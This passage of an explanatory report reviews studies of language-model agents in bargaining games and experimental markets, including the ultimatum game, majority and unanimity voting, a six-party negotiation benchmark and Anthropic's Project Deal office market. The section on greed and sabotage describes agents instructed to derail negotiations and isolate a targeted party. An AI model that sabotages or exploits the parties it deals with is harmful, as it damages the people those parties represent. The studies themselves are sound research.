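
### Why might a model accept so little?

Models may have been trained on descriptions of the ultimatum game, which appears in many textbooks and articles. Tak and colleagues suggest that this may explain why emotions had such consistent effects on refusals. But a model could follow either of two examples in that literature, the selfish player of theory, who accepts low offers, or the people in experiments who refuse them.

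GPT-4o's minimum of $1 matches the theory, though a model could also reach it by simple calculation, since $1 is more than nothing. But both the theory and the calculation would lead a model to give nothing in the dictator game, and GPT-4o gave half. It would have to follow the theory when setting its minimum and a social norm when deciding how much to give.

A model may also fail to reproduce a well-known human result. In the endowment effect, people ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3-4B did the reverse in Tak and colleagues' tests, with an average selling price of 5.17 and an average buying price of 7.89 for the same objects. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may have pushed the model towards prices that seemed fair and away from prices that favoured itself. For a bargaining agent, this is more worrying than a low minimum acceptable offer in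 a one-shot game, because the agent would lose money both as a buyer and as a seller.

Training for helpfulness could also explain GPT-4o's two answers. Yadav and colleagues likewise suspect that cooperative training held back their greedy agents, though they acknowledge that they didn't compare the models with versions from before that training. But DeepSeek-V3, which is also a chat model trained to be useful to people, did not accept less than people did. If this kind of training lowers the minimum offer a model will accept, the effect is not noticeable in every model.

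The wording of the question may matter as much as any of this. Wang and colleagues ask for a minimum and let the model write freely around its answer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks for a minimum, but it tells the model that it is a responder and requires a whole number with no other text, which leaves no room for visible reasoning. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) names the game in capital letters at the top of the prompt and asks the model to accept or reject one particular offer.

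When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of options in steps of $5, or $1 in one game with smaller sums, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. Some of that change came from the list itself, because a responder that would have answered $1 could not do so when the options were in $5 steps.

Assigned personas affected responders more than players in any other role. The researchers tried 14 personas on each of the four models, including an elderly assistant, an assistant with a college education and a mathematician. The lowest offer the responder would accept changed significantly in 29 of the 56 cases, while contributions in a game about paying into a shared fund changed in only seven. The models also had a persona in the main test, where they were all told to be a helpful assistant, so those results may not hold for a firm's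 agent told to act as a tough purchasing manager.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that the minimum will move when an experimenter changes one particular thing and leaves the payoffs alone.

| Possible reason for a low minimum | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the famous game | Disguise it, for example as two firms dividing a refund that lapses if they disagree | The minimum changes once the game is hard to recognise |
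| Wording | Rephrase the question or change the answer format | Equivalent versions give different minimums |
| Assigned persona | Remove the "helpful assistant" line or name another role | The minimum follows the role |
| Training to be agreeable | Compare the same model before and after that training | The minimum is low only afterwards |

Changing the sum to be split is of limited use for detecting recall. A model that has read that people refuse offers below about 20 or 30 per cent can apply that percentage to any sum, and would then look just like a model with a stable preference. Disguising the game makes recall harder, although a capable model may still recognise the structure and mention it in its reasoning.

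Disguising the game can also change how players judge an offer, not just whether they recognise the game. A story about two firms dividing a refund, for example, may bring to mind rules about who paid what, which might change the minimum offer that people accept as well as the minimum that agents accept. The disguised game therefore needs its own human comparison group.

The reasons can also combine. A model might recognise the game and then choose the known answer that best suits a helpful assistant. An experimenter would have to vary the disguise and the persona both separately and together to detect this.

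Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, which in a one-shot ultimatum game means accepting any positive offer. GPT-4o did not reason before answering, but many newer models do. A newer model could therefore accept low offers because it is maximising its gains rather than because it is agreeable. The dictator game can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that maximises its own money should keep everything.

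### More than one proposer or responder

All these language-model studies of the ultimatum game pair one proposer with one responder. Adding a second responder would be a particularly good test, because the explanations make different predictions. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second responder lowers the minimum that responders can sustain, from a third to a quarter of the sum when *a* = 1. A language model that repeats a figure for the ordinary game from its training data should keep the same minimum. A language model that only maximizes its own payoff would accept any positive offer in both versions.

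DeepSeek-V3 would be a better subject for this test than GPT-4o, whose minimum of $1 can hardly fall any lower.

When an AI agent receives offers from two proposers, its refusal of the worse offer is informative only if it could have accepted both, as people could in Otto and Dittmer's experiment. A refusal would then suggest that the agent is comparing the offers and not just considering how much money it would receive.

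### Refusing on someone else's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, examined whether people find it acceptable for an agent to refuse an offer on someone's behalf. They asked a representative sample of 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer from 0 to 10 out of 10. One group considered a human proposer and a human responder. In the second group's scenario, the responder had delegated the decision to a language model, and in the third group's scenario, the proposer had done so.

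Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the rating that most others in their group chose. The ratings therefore measure what they think the shared norm is, which may differ from their own opinion.

Overall, people did not rate a rejection by a language model significantly differently from a rejection by a person, but this does not prove that they see the two as equal. On a scale from −1 to 1, rejecting an offer of nothing scored about 0.11 lower when a model did it, and the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.20. The gap was about 0.08 or 0.09 for offers of 1 and 2. None of these differences was significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 offers separately, but the model's rejection scored lower in all three cases, and these are the offers an agent is most likely to refuse as unfair. The safest interpretation is that people do not strongly object to an agent refusing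 offers on someone's behalf.

People were more critical of models that made offers. They rated rejecting an offer of more than half as more appropriate when the offer came from a model than when it came from a person, by 0.12 to 0.17 on the same scale. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as disapproval of a machine that is too generous with its principal's money. Ratings did not clearly differ for offers below half. But in a separate study of the dictator game with 1,153 people in Britain, participants found it less appropriate for a model than for a person to impose a low share on someone who could not refuse.

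The raters had no stake in the offers they judged. A principal may approve of such refusals in general and still want the money.

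## How do agents bargain when all parties share one negotiation?

When all parties share one negotiation, a single refusal blocks the deal if the voting rule requires everyone to agree, but if a majority is enough, the party that refused may be bound by terms it voted against.

### What a vote costs

Baron and Ferejohn published the standard model in 1989. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to divide a total of 1. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a split, and all three vote on it. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random, possibly the same one. The players care only about their own shares, and they are patient, meaning that a share is worth as much to them later as now.

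Before each round, all three are in the same position, so each can expect 1/3 on average if play continues. Ben will therefore vote for a proposal that gives him 1/3 and against one that gives him less. If chance picks Ana to propose, the voting rule determines how many of the others she must offer 1/3 to pass her proposal.

| Rule | Votes Ana must buy | Ana keeps | Ben gets | Carla gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
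| Majority | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under majority rule, Ana could just as well have picked Carla as her partner. Each player has a one in three chance of proposing and keeping 2/3, a one in three chance of being the partner and getting 1/3, and a one in three chance of getting nothing. Each player's expected share is therefore 1/3, as we assumed at the start. If each round of waiting shrank the sum by 10 per cent, Ana would need to offer only 0.30 for each vote, and she would keep 0.70 under majority rule and 0.40 under unanimity.

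The model also assumes that players ignore earlier rounds. Without that assumption, patient players could sustain many other splits by threatening to punish anyone who departs from them.

Carla gets the worst possible offer, and Ana loses nothing if Carla refuses it. In the ultimatum game, Carla could at least have kept the proposer from getting any money by refusing. Ben could block the deal, but he might then be the one who gets nothing in the next round.

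A dislike of inequality makes Ben accept less money because he minds exclusion so much. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, he would sell his vote for 0.30. At that price, the proposer's utility is 0.70, the partner's is 0.10 and the excluded player's is −0.50. Ben would be equally likely to get each of these in another round, so his average utility would be 0.10, the same as if he accepted.

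### What people do under each rule

People tend to share more equally under majority rule than the model predicts. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, found this in games where the sum could grow while the players waited. In such games, majority rule can also waste money. Suppose three players can split 1 today or 1.2 from the next round on, and each expects 0.4 from waiting. Under majority rule Ana needs only one other vote, so she can pay Ben 0.4 and keep 0.6. That is more than she expects from waiting, so she makes the deal and the group loses 0.2. Under unanimity she would have to pay both other players 0.4 and keep only 0.2, so she waits. The laboratory results supported the prediction that unanimity avoids this waste.

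Requiring unanimity can slow agreement, which is a drawback when delay hurts the parties. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity than under majority rule, and groups took longer to agree. In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), they found that proposals also fail more often in larger groups under either rule.

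In the model, a dislike of having less than others makes votes cheaper, so it can't explain by itself why people share more equally. People may also share more equally because they find the game hard to think through. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) starts from a version in which everyone knows the order of proposers. If Ana proposes first, Ben second and Carla third, Carla would buy Ben's vote in the third round and give Ana nothing. Ana would therefore support Ben's proposal in the second round for nothing, and he would keep the whole sum. Since Carla would gain nothing by waiting, Ana gets Carla's vote for nothing in the first round and keeps the whole sum herself.

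In the paper's model, the less sure a proposer is that the others will follow this reasoning, the more it has to offer. Its best offer moves towards an even split with one partner, and the third player still gets nothing. In the laboratory, outcomes also became more equal as the game became more complex.

### Language models with and without a veto

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared the two rules in games where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose the final offer from a menu of eight plans, and then all three voted. If the vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan on each menu left all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran each of these games in two versions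 under each rule, for 24 votes per rule.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. None of those 15 had all three votes, so the same ballots would have blocked them all under unanimity. When unanimity did apply, only two offers passed, both of them good for everyone. The veto protected the weakest party, but in the other 22 cases the groups ended with the fallback even though a plan that would have helped all three was available.

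A proposer in the Baron-Ferejohn model would not let this happen, because when it needs every vote it pays for every vote. Ali looked more closely at the proposers in 60 new games under unanimity, this time with the open model Qwen3-Next-80B and only four plans per game. Before each offer, the representative whose group had most to fear publicly asked for a particular plan. In one game the groups faced these payoffs:

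| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan worth 77 to its own group, the requesting party voted no, and everyone got the fallback, which was worth 41 to the proposer. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57 to itself that also helped the other two. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the requesting party for blocking a deal, although it had asked for one that all three had reason to accept.

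In all 60 games the requesting party asked for a plan that helped everyone, but only six games ended in agreement on such a plan. The number rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. That is still no better than chance, since a proposer choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about 30 times. A proposer that always granted the request would have done so in all 60 games. Even when it saw these counts, the proposer may have been picking a plan marked "three" without thinking about votes.

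The voters were more predictable. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. Sixteen of the 37 were the compromise that favoured the proposer, and no voter rejected it as unfair. But each voter had instructions to maximise its own group's payoff and saw only that payoff and the fallback, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a concern for fairness. The study is also a preprint, and it used one model for every party, choosing from a few options with known payoffs.

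### Who ends up outside the deal

In the Baron-Ferejohn model the proposer picks a partner at random, but real proposers may have preferences. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether people avoid partners they believe to be AI. Their final analysis covered 2,234 American participants, who played in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds, and any two players could settle on a split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision. Players did not see their own label.

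In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 that those labelled human earned.

| | AI label | Human label | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 83.5% | 88.2% | 29% |
| Average payoff when part of the deal | £0.873 | £0.996 | 71% |

Poor terms therefore accounted for more of the loss than exclusion did. The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted. But each player knew that the other two could settle without them, so we can't conclude that the gap would have remained if players had been able to veto a deal.

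Players made lower opening offers to opponents they believed were AI. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening proposal gave the human 3.33 points on average and the AI 2.39, 28 per cent less. In Dvorak and colleagues' two-person ultimatum game, people offered ChatGPT only about 6 per cent less than they offered a person. The games differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the larger difference is that a player with two possible partners can risk offending one of them.

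The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160) or as acting for a human (£0.148), although the data don't rule out a small difference. Someone who sends an agent into a group negotiation may therefore get worse terms just because the others know it is an AI. A real agent might also bargain better or worse than the people labeled as AI here.

Language-model agents also choose partners when they form teams, but so far we have learned little from this about unfair exclusion. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), agents sorted themselves into teams with complementary skills. A team's value is its combined skill minus a penalty for coordination, and members share it equally, so they don't bargain over the split. In the paper's worked example, two agents get 0.10 each as a pair and 0.02 each if a third joins. By the same formula,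 each of the three would get at least 0.30 by working alone, so the agent outside the pair loses nothing.

### Six parties and a building project

Groups often negotiate over more than how to divide one sum. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built a set of games in which six parties negotiate over five issues. The main game is based on HarborCo, a classroom exercise about building a sports complex, according to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025).

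One party, the developer, proposes the project. A second funds it and has a veto. The others include allies who want a better deal, parties such as environmentalists who want to limit the project, and outright opponents. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum score below which it prefers no deal.

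The developer opens with its ideal deal. The agents then speak one at a time for 24 rounds, and the developer makes a final proposal. The proposal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the developer and the party with the veto. Only 55 of the 720 deals do so, and 12 meet all six minimums. The rule is stricter than a majority vote but looser than unanimity, because a deal can fall short for any one of the other four parties.

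No agent votes on the final proposal. Software compares each party's score with its minimum, so the game tests whether agents can find an acceptable deal, not whether they would refuse an unfair one. In the early results, now mainly of historical interest, GPT-4 agents found an acceptable final deal in 81 per cent of games and satisfied all six parties in 33 per cent, compared with 20 and 8 per cent for GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 played the developer in a group of GPT-4 agents, the success rate fell to 50 per cent and every party's results were worse.

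### Greed and sabotage

Abdelnabi and colleagues normally told agents to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal and to try to accommodate the others. They told some agents to be greedy, getting as much as possible for themselves while still aiming for a deal. In other games, one agent tried to sabotage the talks. It scored more if they failed, and was told to isolate one party by pushing deals that this party would oppose and others might support. A successful deal then had to satisfy all five other parties.

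Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with other models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*. The table gives the percentage of games with a successful final deal. The GPT-4 results are from the original study.

| Instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81 | 55 | 85 |
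| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy developer | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy allies of the developer | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' figures support only part of the claim that greed and sabotage hurt the group, though the team considers it confirmed. With GPT-4o mini, the group reached more deals in four of the five altered games than when everyone compromised. Each figure comes from only about 20 games, so even a difference of 20 points could be chance. Only a greedy developer lowered the success rate in every column, and the drop was large for GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B. The developer makes the final proposal and can't be outvoted, so it has the same kind of power as Ana in the Baron-Ferejohn model, but more of it.

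Greed and sabotage had a more consistent effect on who got what. In the original study, the developer's final deal sometimes gave a greedy agent too much at the expense of the others or the developer. A party scored lower when the saboteur was told to target it. This was especially so when the saboteur's interests matched those of the developer and the veto holder, because the three could then form a powerful bloc. The replication found the same tendencies. A group can therefore reach as many deals as before while one member does much worse out of them.

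The success rates are a poor guide to which model negotiates best. Mistral-Small, an open model, succeeded in 80 per cent of the main games. In one alternative scenario it never succeeded, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80 per cent of games. In another, Mistral-Small succeeded in 40 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B in 30 per cent. Two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 and 95 per cent in the main game, which leaves little room to measure better performance.

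Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also wrote a simple program that takes an earlier deal and changes one issue at a time, in random order, until the deal meets the program's own minimum. In the main game, it satisfied all six parties 47 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. The replicators found errors in the original scoring code too. The code lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points, and if the final proposal was unreadable, it counted the developer's last readable one instead. Both errors could inflate the success rates, though the replicators do not think such bugs invalidate the original results.

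### Trading chips in front of a third player

Any two parties can also trade while the rest watch, instead of the whole group voting on one deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such a game to compare people, language models and a programmed agent from identical starting positions.

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, in versions of the game with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player's values for the other colours are private and drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Over nine turns, each player makes three proposals to trade some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade, and if only one accepts, that player trades. Everyone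 sees all players' chips and all past proposals, but not the others' values. At the end, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

A player who refuses an offer in this game can't stop anyone else from trading. As in the ultimatum game with two responders, if one player turns down a low offer, the other may accept it.

### The most a group could gain

To judge how well a group did, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that any set of trades could produce. They used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation within fixed limits. If player *i* values a chip of colour *g* at *v*ᵢ(*g*) and ends with *x*ᵢ(*g*) of them, the program chooses the numbers *x* to maximise

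the sum of *v*ᵢ(*g*) × *x*ᵢ(*g*) over all players and colours

under the conditions that the total number of chips of each colour stays the same, that nobody ends with a negative number of chips, and that nobody ends worse off than they began.

Take a game with red and green chips, in which the players value red at $0.90, $0.60 and $0.20.

| Player | Value of a red chip | Chips at the start | Chips in the best allocation | Gain |
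|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | 10 red, 10 green | 25 red, 0 green | $8.50 |
| 2 | $0.60 | 10 red, 10 green | 5 red, 16 green | $0 |
| 3 | $0.20 | 10 red, 10 green | 0 red, 14 green | $0 |

Red chips are worth most to Player 1, who should collect as many as possible. Player 3's ten red chips are worth $2 to Player 3, so Player 1 can get them for four green chips. Player 1 can then trade the other six green chips to Player 2 for five red ones, which uses up Player 1's green chips. The upper bound on the group's total gain is $8.50, so a group that gained $5.10 in total would score 60 per cent.

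The program finds this allocation using everyone's values, so players who know only their own can't expect to reach it. The bound also doesn't measure fairness, since in this example the perfect score gives one player the entire gain.

### Similar totals, different bargaining

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games in groups of three and kept their gains from one of their two games. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of agents running Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after each response. These are the average shares of the upper bound that each kind of group reached:

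| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The Bayesian agents' lead over people was statistically clear with three and four colours but not with two. Prompting the language models to draft several proposals and choose among them changed the results little.

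The proposals themselves were quite different. The next table shows the average proposal in the three-colour game.

| Proposer | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted proposals | The same, refused proposals | Proposer's gain per accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.04 | 0.84 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.92 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | 1.08 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.94 | 0.78 | $3.17 |

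People tended to trade chips nearly one for one. GPT-4o often offered many more chips than it asked for, and other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they earned far more from the trades that went through.

The researchers see the one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness norms. But equal numbers of chips are rarely worth equal amounts, and a player can profit from giving more chips than they get. For example, a player who values blue chips at $0.20 and green chips at $0.50 gains $0.90 by trading eight blue for five green. Players couldn't see each other's values, so the number of chips was the only measure of balance they shared, and an even swap is also easy to work out. In a survey after the game, 112 responses described trying to make a profit and 56 described working together, and neither approach was associated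 with better results.

GPT-4o's small gains are harder to explain as clever trading. It was told to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, yet some of its proposals would have lost money. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same instructions, and in the two-colour game it lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the models too ready to concede. Arithmetic errors may also have contributed. Human players could see how a proposal would change the value of their chips before they sent it, while the models' basic prompt left proposers to work that out. A model responding to an offer did see its exact gain or loss, which may have made it easier to judge an offer than to make one.

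### How the Bayesian agents chose an offer

A Bayesian agent looks for the proposal with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other two will accept. It assumes that each of them accepts any proposal that leaves them better off.

Suppose the agent values red chips at $0.90 each and wants ten of them in exchange for green ones. Nine green chips are worth $4.50, so another player gains from the trade if that player values red below $0.45. Before the first trade, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the two other players values red that low. The agent would gain $4.50 from the trade, so the offer is worth $2.82 on average. Offering ten green chips would raise the chance of success to 69 per cent but reduce the gain to $4.00, for an average of $2.77, so the agent offers nine. With only one other player, ten would be the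 better offer.

If both players refuse, the agent concludes that neither player's value is below $0.45 and offers a higher price next time. The refusal uses up one turn but helps the agent make better offers later.

This method suits the game because the agent knows the range of possible values and the other Bayesian agents accept every profitable offer. People who resent lopsided offers might refuse some profitable ones, and the agent would then draw the wrong conclusion about their values.

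### Regret with and without a choice

Qian and colleagues also checked whether a better opportunity came up in a later turn after each profitable trade or refusal. They called missing it forced regret if an earlier trade had used up the chips the player needed, and unforced regret if the player could have taken the better option but didn't.

In one example, Player 3 values blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10. On the first turn, Player 1 offers nine blue for nine red, and Player 3 accepts and gains $1.80. On the second turn, Player 2 offers ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00. Player 3 has only one red chip left and can't take the offer, so the regret is forced.

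Later in the same game, Player 1 offers Player 2 two green chips for three blue ones. Player 2 values blue at $0.30, so the trade would bring in $1.00 and cost $0.90. Player 2 has the chips but declines, and never makes up the lost 10 cents, which is avoidable regret.

Forced regret can occur even when a player chooses reasonably. Player 3 could not have known on the first turn that a slightly better offer was coming, and Maya's rule for a queue of buyers also accepts some offers that later turn out to be too low. A high rate is more concerning because it suggests that a player habitually commits too early. Qian and colleagues found a high rate among the GPT-4o agents, which accepted most offers and often lacked the chips for better ones later. Most of the proposals that the Bayesian agents accepted led to no regret.

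### What happens when the groups mix?

The experiment never mixed different kinds of player in the same group, so the similar totals of people and GPT-4o are easy to misread. When every member of a group makes generous offers, each gets back what it gives away when the others propose. These concessions don't change the group's total, because one member's loss is another's gain. If a GPT-4o agent were grouped with two Bayesian agents, it might keep making generous offers and receive only stingy ones. Its principal would then do much worse than the 62 per cent suggests, even if the group as a whole did well.

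Both main language models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini. About 90 per cent of these models' offers swapped one chip for another. Such swaps rarely lost money but usually made little, and groups of these models gained less than people did.

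## What happens when agents trade for people in open markets?

In Qian and colleagues' chip game, every player knew what each chip was worth to them and had only two possible partners. An agent that sells someone's belongings has to learn what the person wants, find a buyer among dozens of participants and agree on a price. Researchers have tried this with real goods only on a small scale, and the rest of the evidence comes from simulations.

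### A classified market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 with 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

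The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. A program called on them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language without a set protocol, and once trading began they never consulted the people they represented.

Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one market was real, and participants learned which one after answering a survey. In that market, which was all-Opus, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and handed over the goods.

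### The same goods with a stronger agent

The same items were for sale in all four markets, so the researchers could compare an item's price under different agents. The last column gives the probability of seeing a price difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
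| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

The two price effects are each about an eighth of the average price across all four markets, which was $20.05. Both come from a statistical model that adjusts for the item, the market and the agent on the other side. In a simpler comparison of 44 items, each sold once by Opus and once by Haiku, Opus sellers had an advantage of $3.64.

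If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, their price advantages nearly cancel, and the price rises by about 23 cents. The gains from having a stronger agent therefore come mainly from colleagues with weaker ones, although the extra deals may also have created some surplus.

Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the $5.55 gap overstates this transfer because the two averages cover different goods. On the same goods, the buyer's model changed the price by less than half that amount.

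Anthropic also points out that agents were not randomly matched with trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price effects partly reflect skill at searching as well as haggling. Either skill benefits the principal, but the distinction matters for predicting how Opus would do with a single counterparty.

### How rival buyers raised the price of a ruby

One participant was selling a lab-grown ruby. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for it, several buyers competed, and the ruby sold for $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer haggled the price down to $35.

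Opus initially asked for $20 more, which accounts for most of the $30 difference. The other $10 came from bargaining, which ended $5 above one asking price and $5 below the other. A lone buyer has no reason to pay more than the seller asks, so the rise to $65 required another buyer. For example, if one buyer would pay up to $64 and another up to $80, the second has to offer more than $64 to get the ruby, even if the seller would have taken $60.

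Ben's firm offer for the bicycle helped Maya in the same way. But the ruby example doesn't show that Opus is better at making buyers compete. The agents took turns at random and had other purchases to consider, so Haiku may have had fewer interested buyers at the time.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues. Others told theirs to make very low opening offers. The aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid.

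Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more for their items, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which could be chance. The asking price a seller gave in the interview therefore mattered more than the negotiating style they requested.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But sounding tough may do little to change when an agent concedes. Anthropic considers the question open and cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompted their agents did affect the results.

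### Losses that people did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. People represented by Opus agents were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the survey, participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, without the models' names, and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku. This is weak evidence that the model made no difference to them, because if two-thirds of people preferred the Opus result, a test with 28 people would detect it only about 38 per cent of the time. The fairness ratings are better evidence that participants did not notice the losses.

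The losses were also small. The average person took part in five or six deals per market, so worse prices cost someone represented by Haiku perhaps $12 to $15 over the week. That is easy to miss when it is spread across several second-hand deals, and a person might reasonably care more about getting the right snowboard than about saving $3.

Outside an experiment, the loss would be harder to spot, because nobody sees what a different agent would have achieved. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a similar problem with shopping agents, which return a short list without showing the products they left out. A price that seems reasonable to a person may still be worse than another that was available.

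### Choosing a book for someone else

One agent in the real market bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly worked out his taste from a short interview, but it didn't know what he already had.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined how much such gaps in knowledge matter. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and haggled with one another on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

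Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent would have given. The agent and the person agreed on which book was better in 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The result is still much closer to guessing than to knowing the person's taste, though mistakes about two books that someone likes almost equally would do little harm.

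The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Skilful negotiating can't make up for that. If an agent can get either of two books and is right about which one the person prefers 61 per cent of the time, the person gets the less appealing book the other 39 per cent of the time.

An error about what something is worth has the same effect on a sale. If Maya's agent believed she would sell her bicycle for as little as $60, it would accept $80 and record a gain of $20, when she had lost $20. The agent would have applied its rule for refusing low offers correctly, but with the wrong reservation price.

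The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The reruns are a useful check on the office market, which lasted only a week and had four versions, because repetition reduces the role of luck in the trading. But they used the same participants and the same books, so the group of people was no more varied.

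### Trading with colleagues for small sums

Both of these markets were unusually friendly. The buyers and sellers were colleagues at the company that made the agents, which gave them a reason to treat each other well, and nobody had built an agent to exploit the others. Participants in the first market were volunteers, and the typical item there cost $12. The second market was for books that people wanted to give away.

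All the agents were also Claude models, so a weakness they share could have gone unnoticed, just as the chip game hid how readily GPT-4o agents conceded to one another. We also can't learn from this market how Claude would do against a seller trained purely for profit, like the one Liu and colleagues built.

The comparison between Opus and Haiku is more robust than the finding that the market worked overall, because both models traded under the same friendly conditions and were randomly assigned to people. The gap between them could still be larger or smaller among strangers. With more at stake, people might set tighter limits and check the results, but the other side would also have more reason to look for weaknesses.

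### The first proposal to arrive

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market at Microsoft with synthetic customers and businesses. The main version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items or services and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with any number of them, and pay for any order a business proposed.

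A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items, so the customer's gain was

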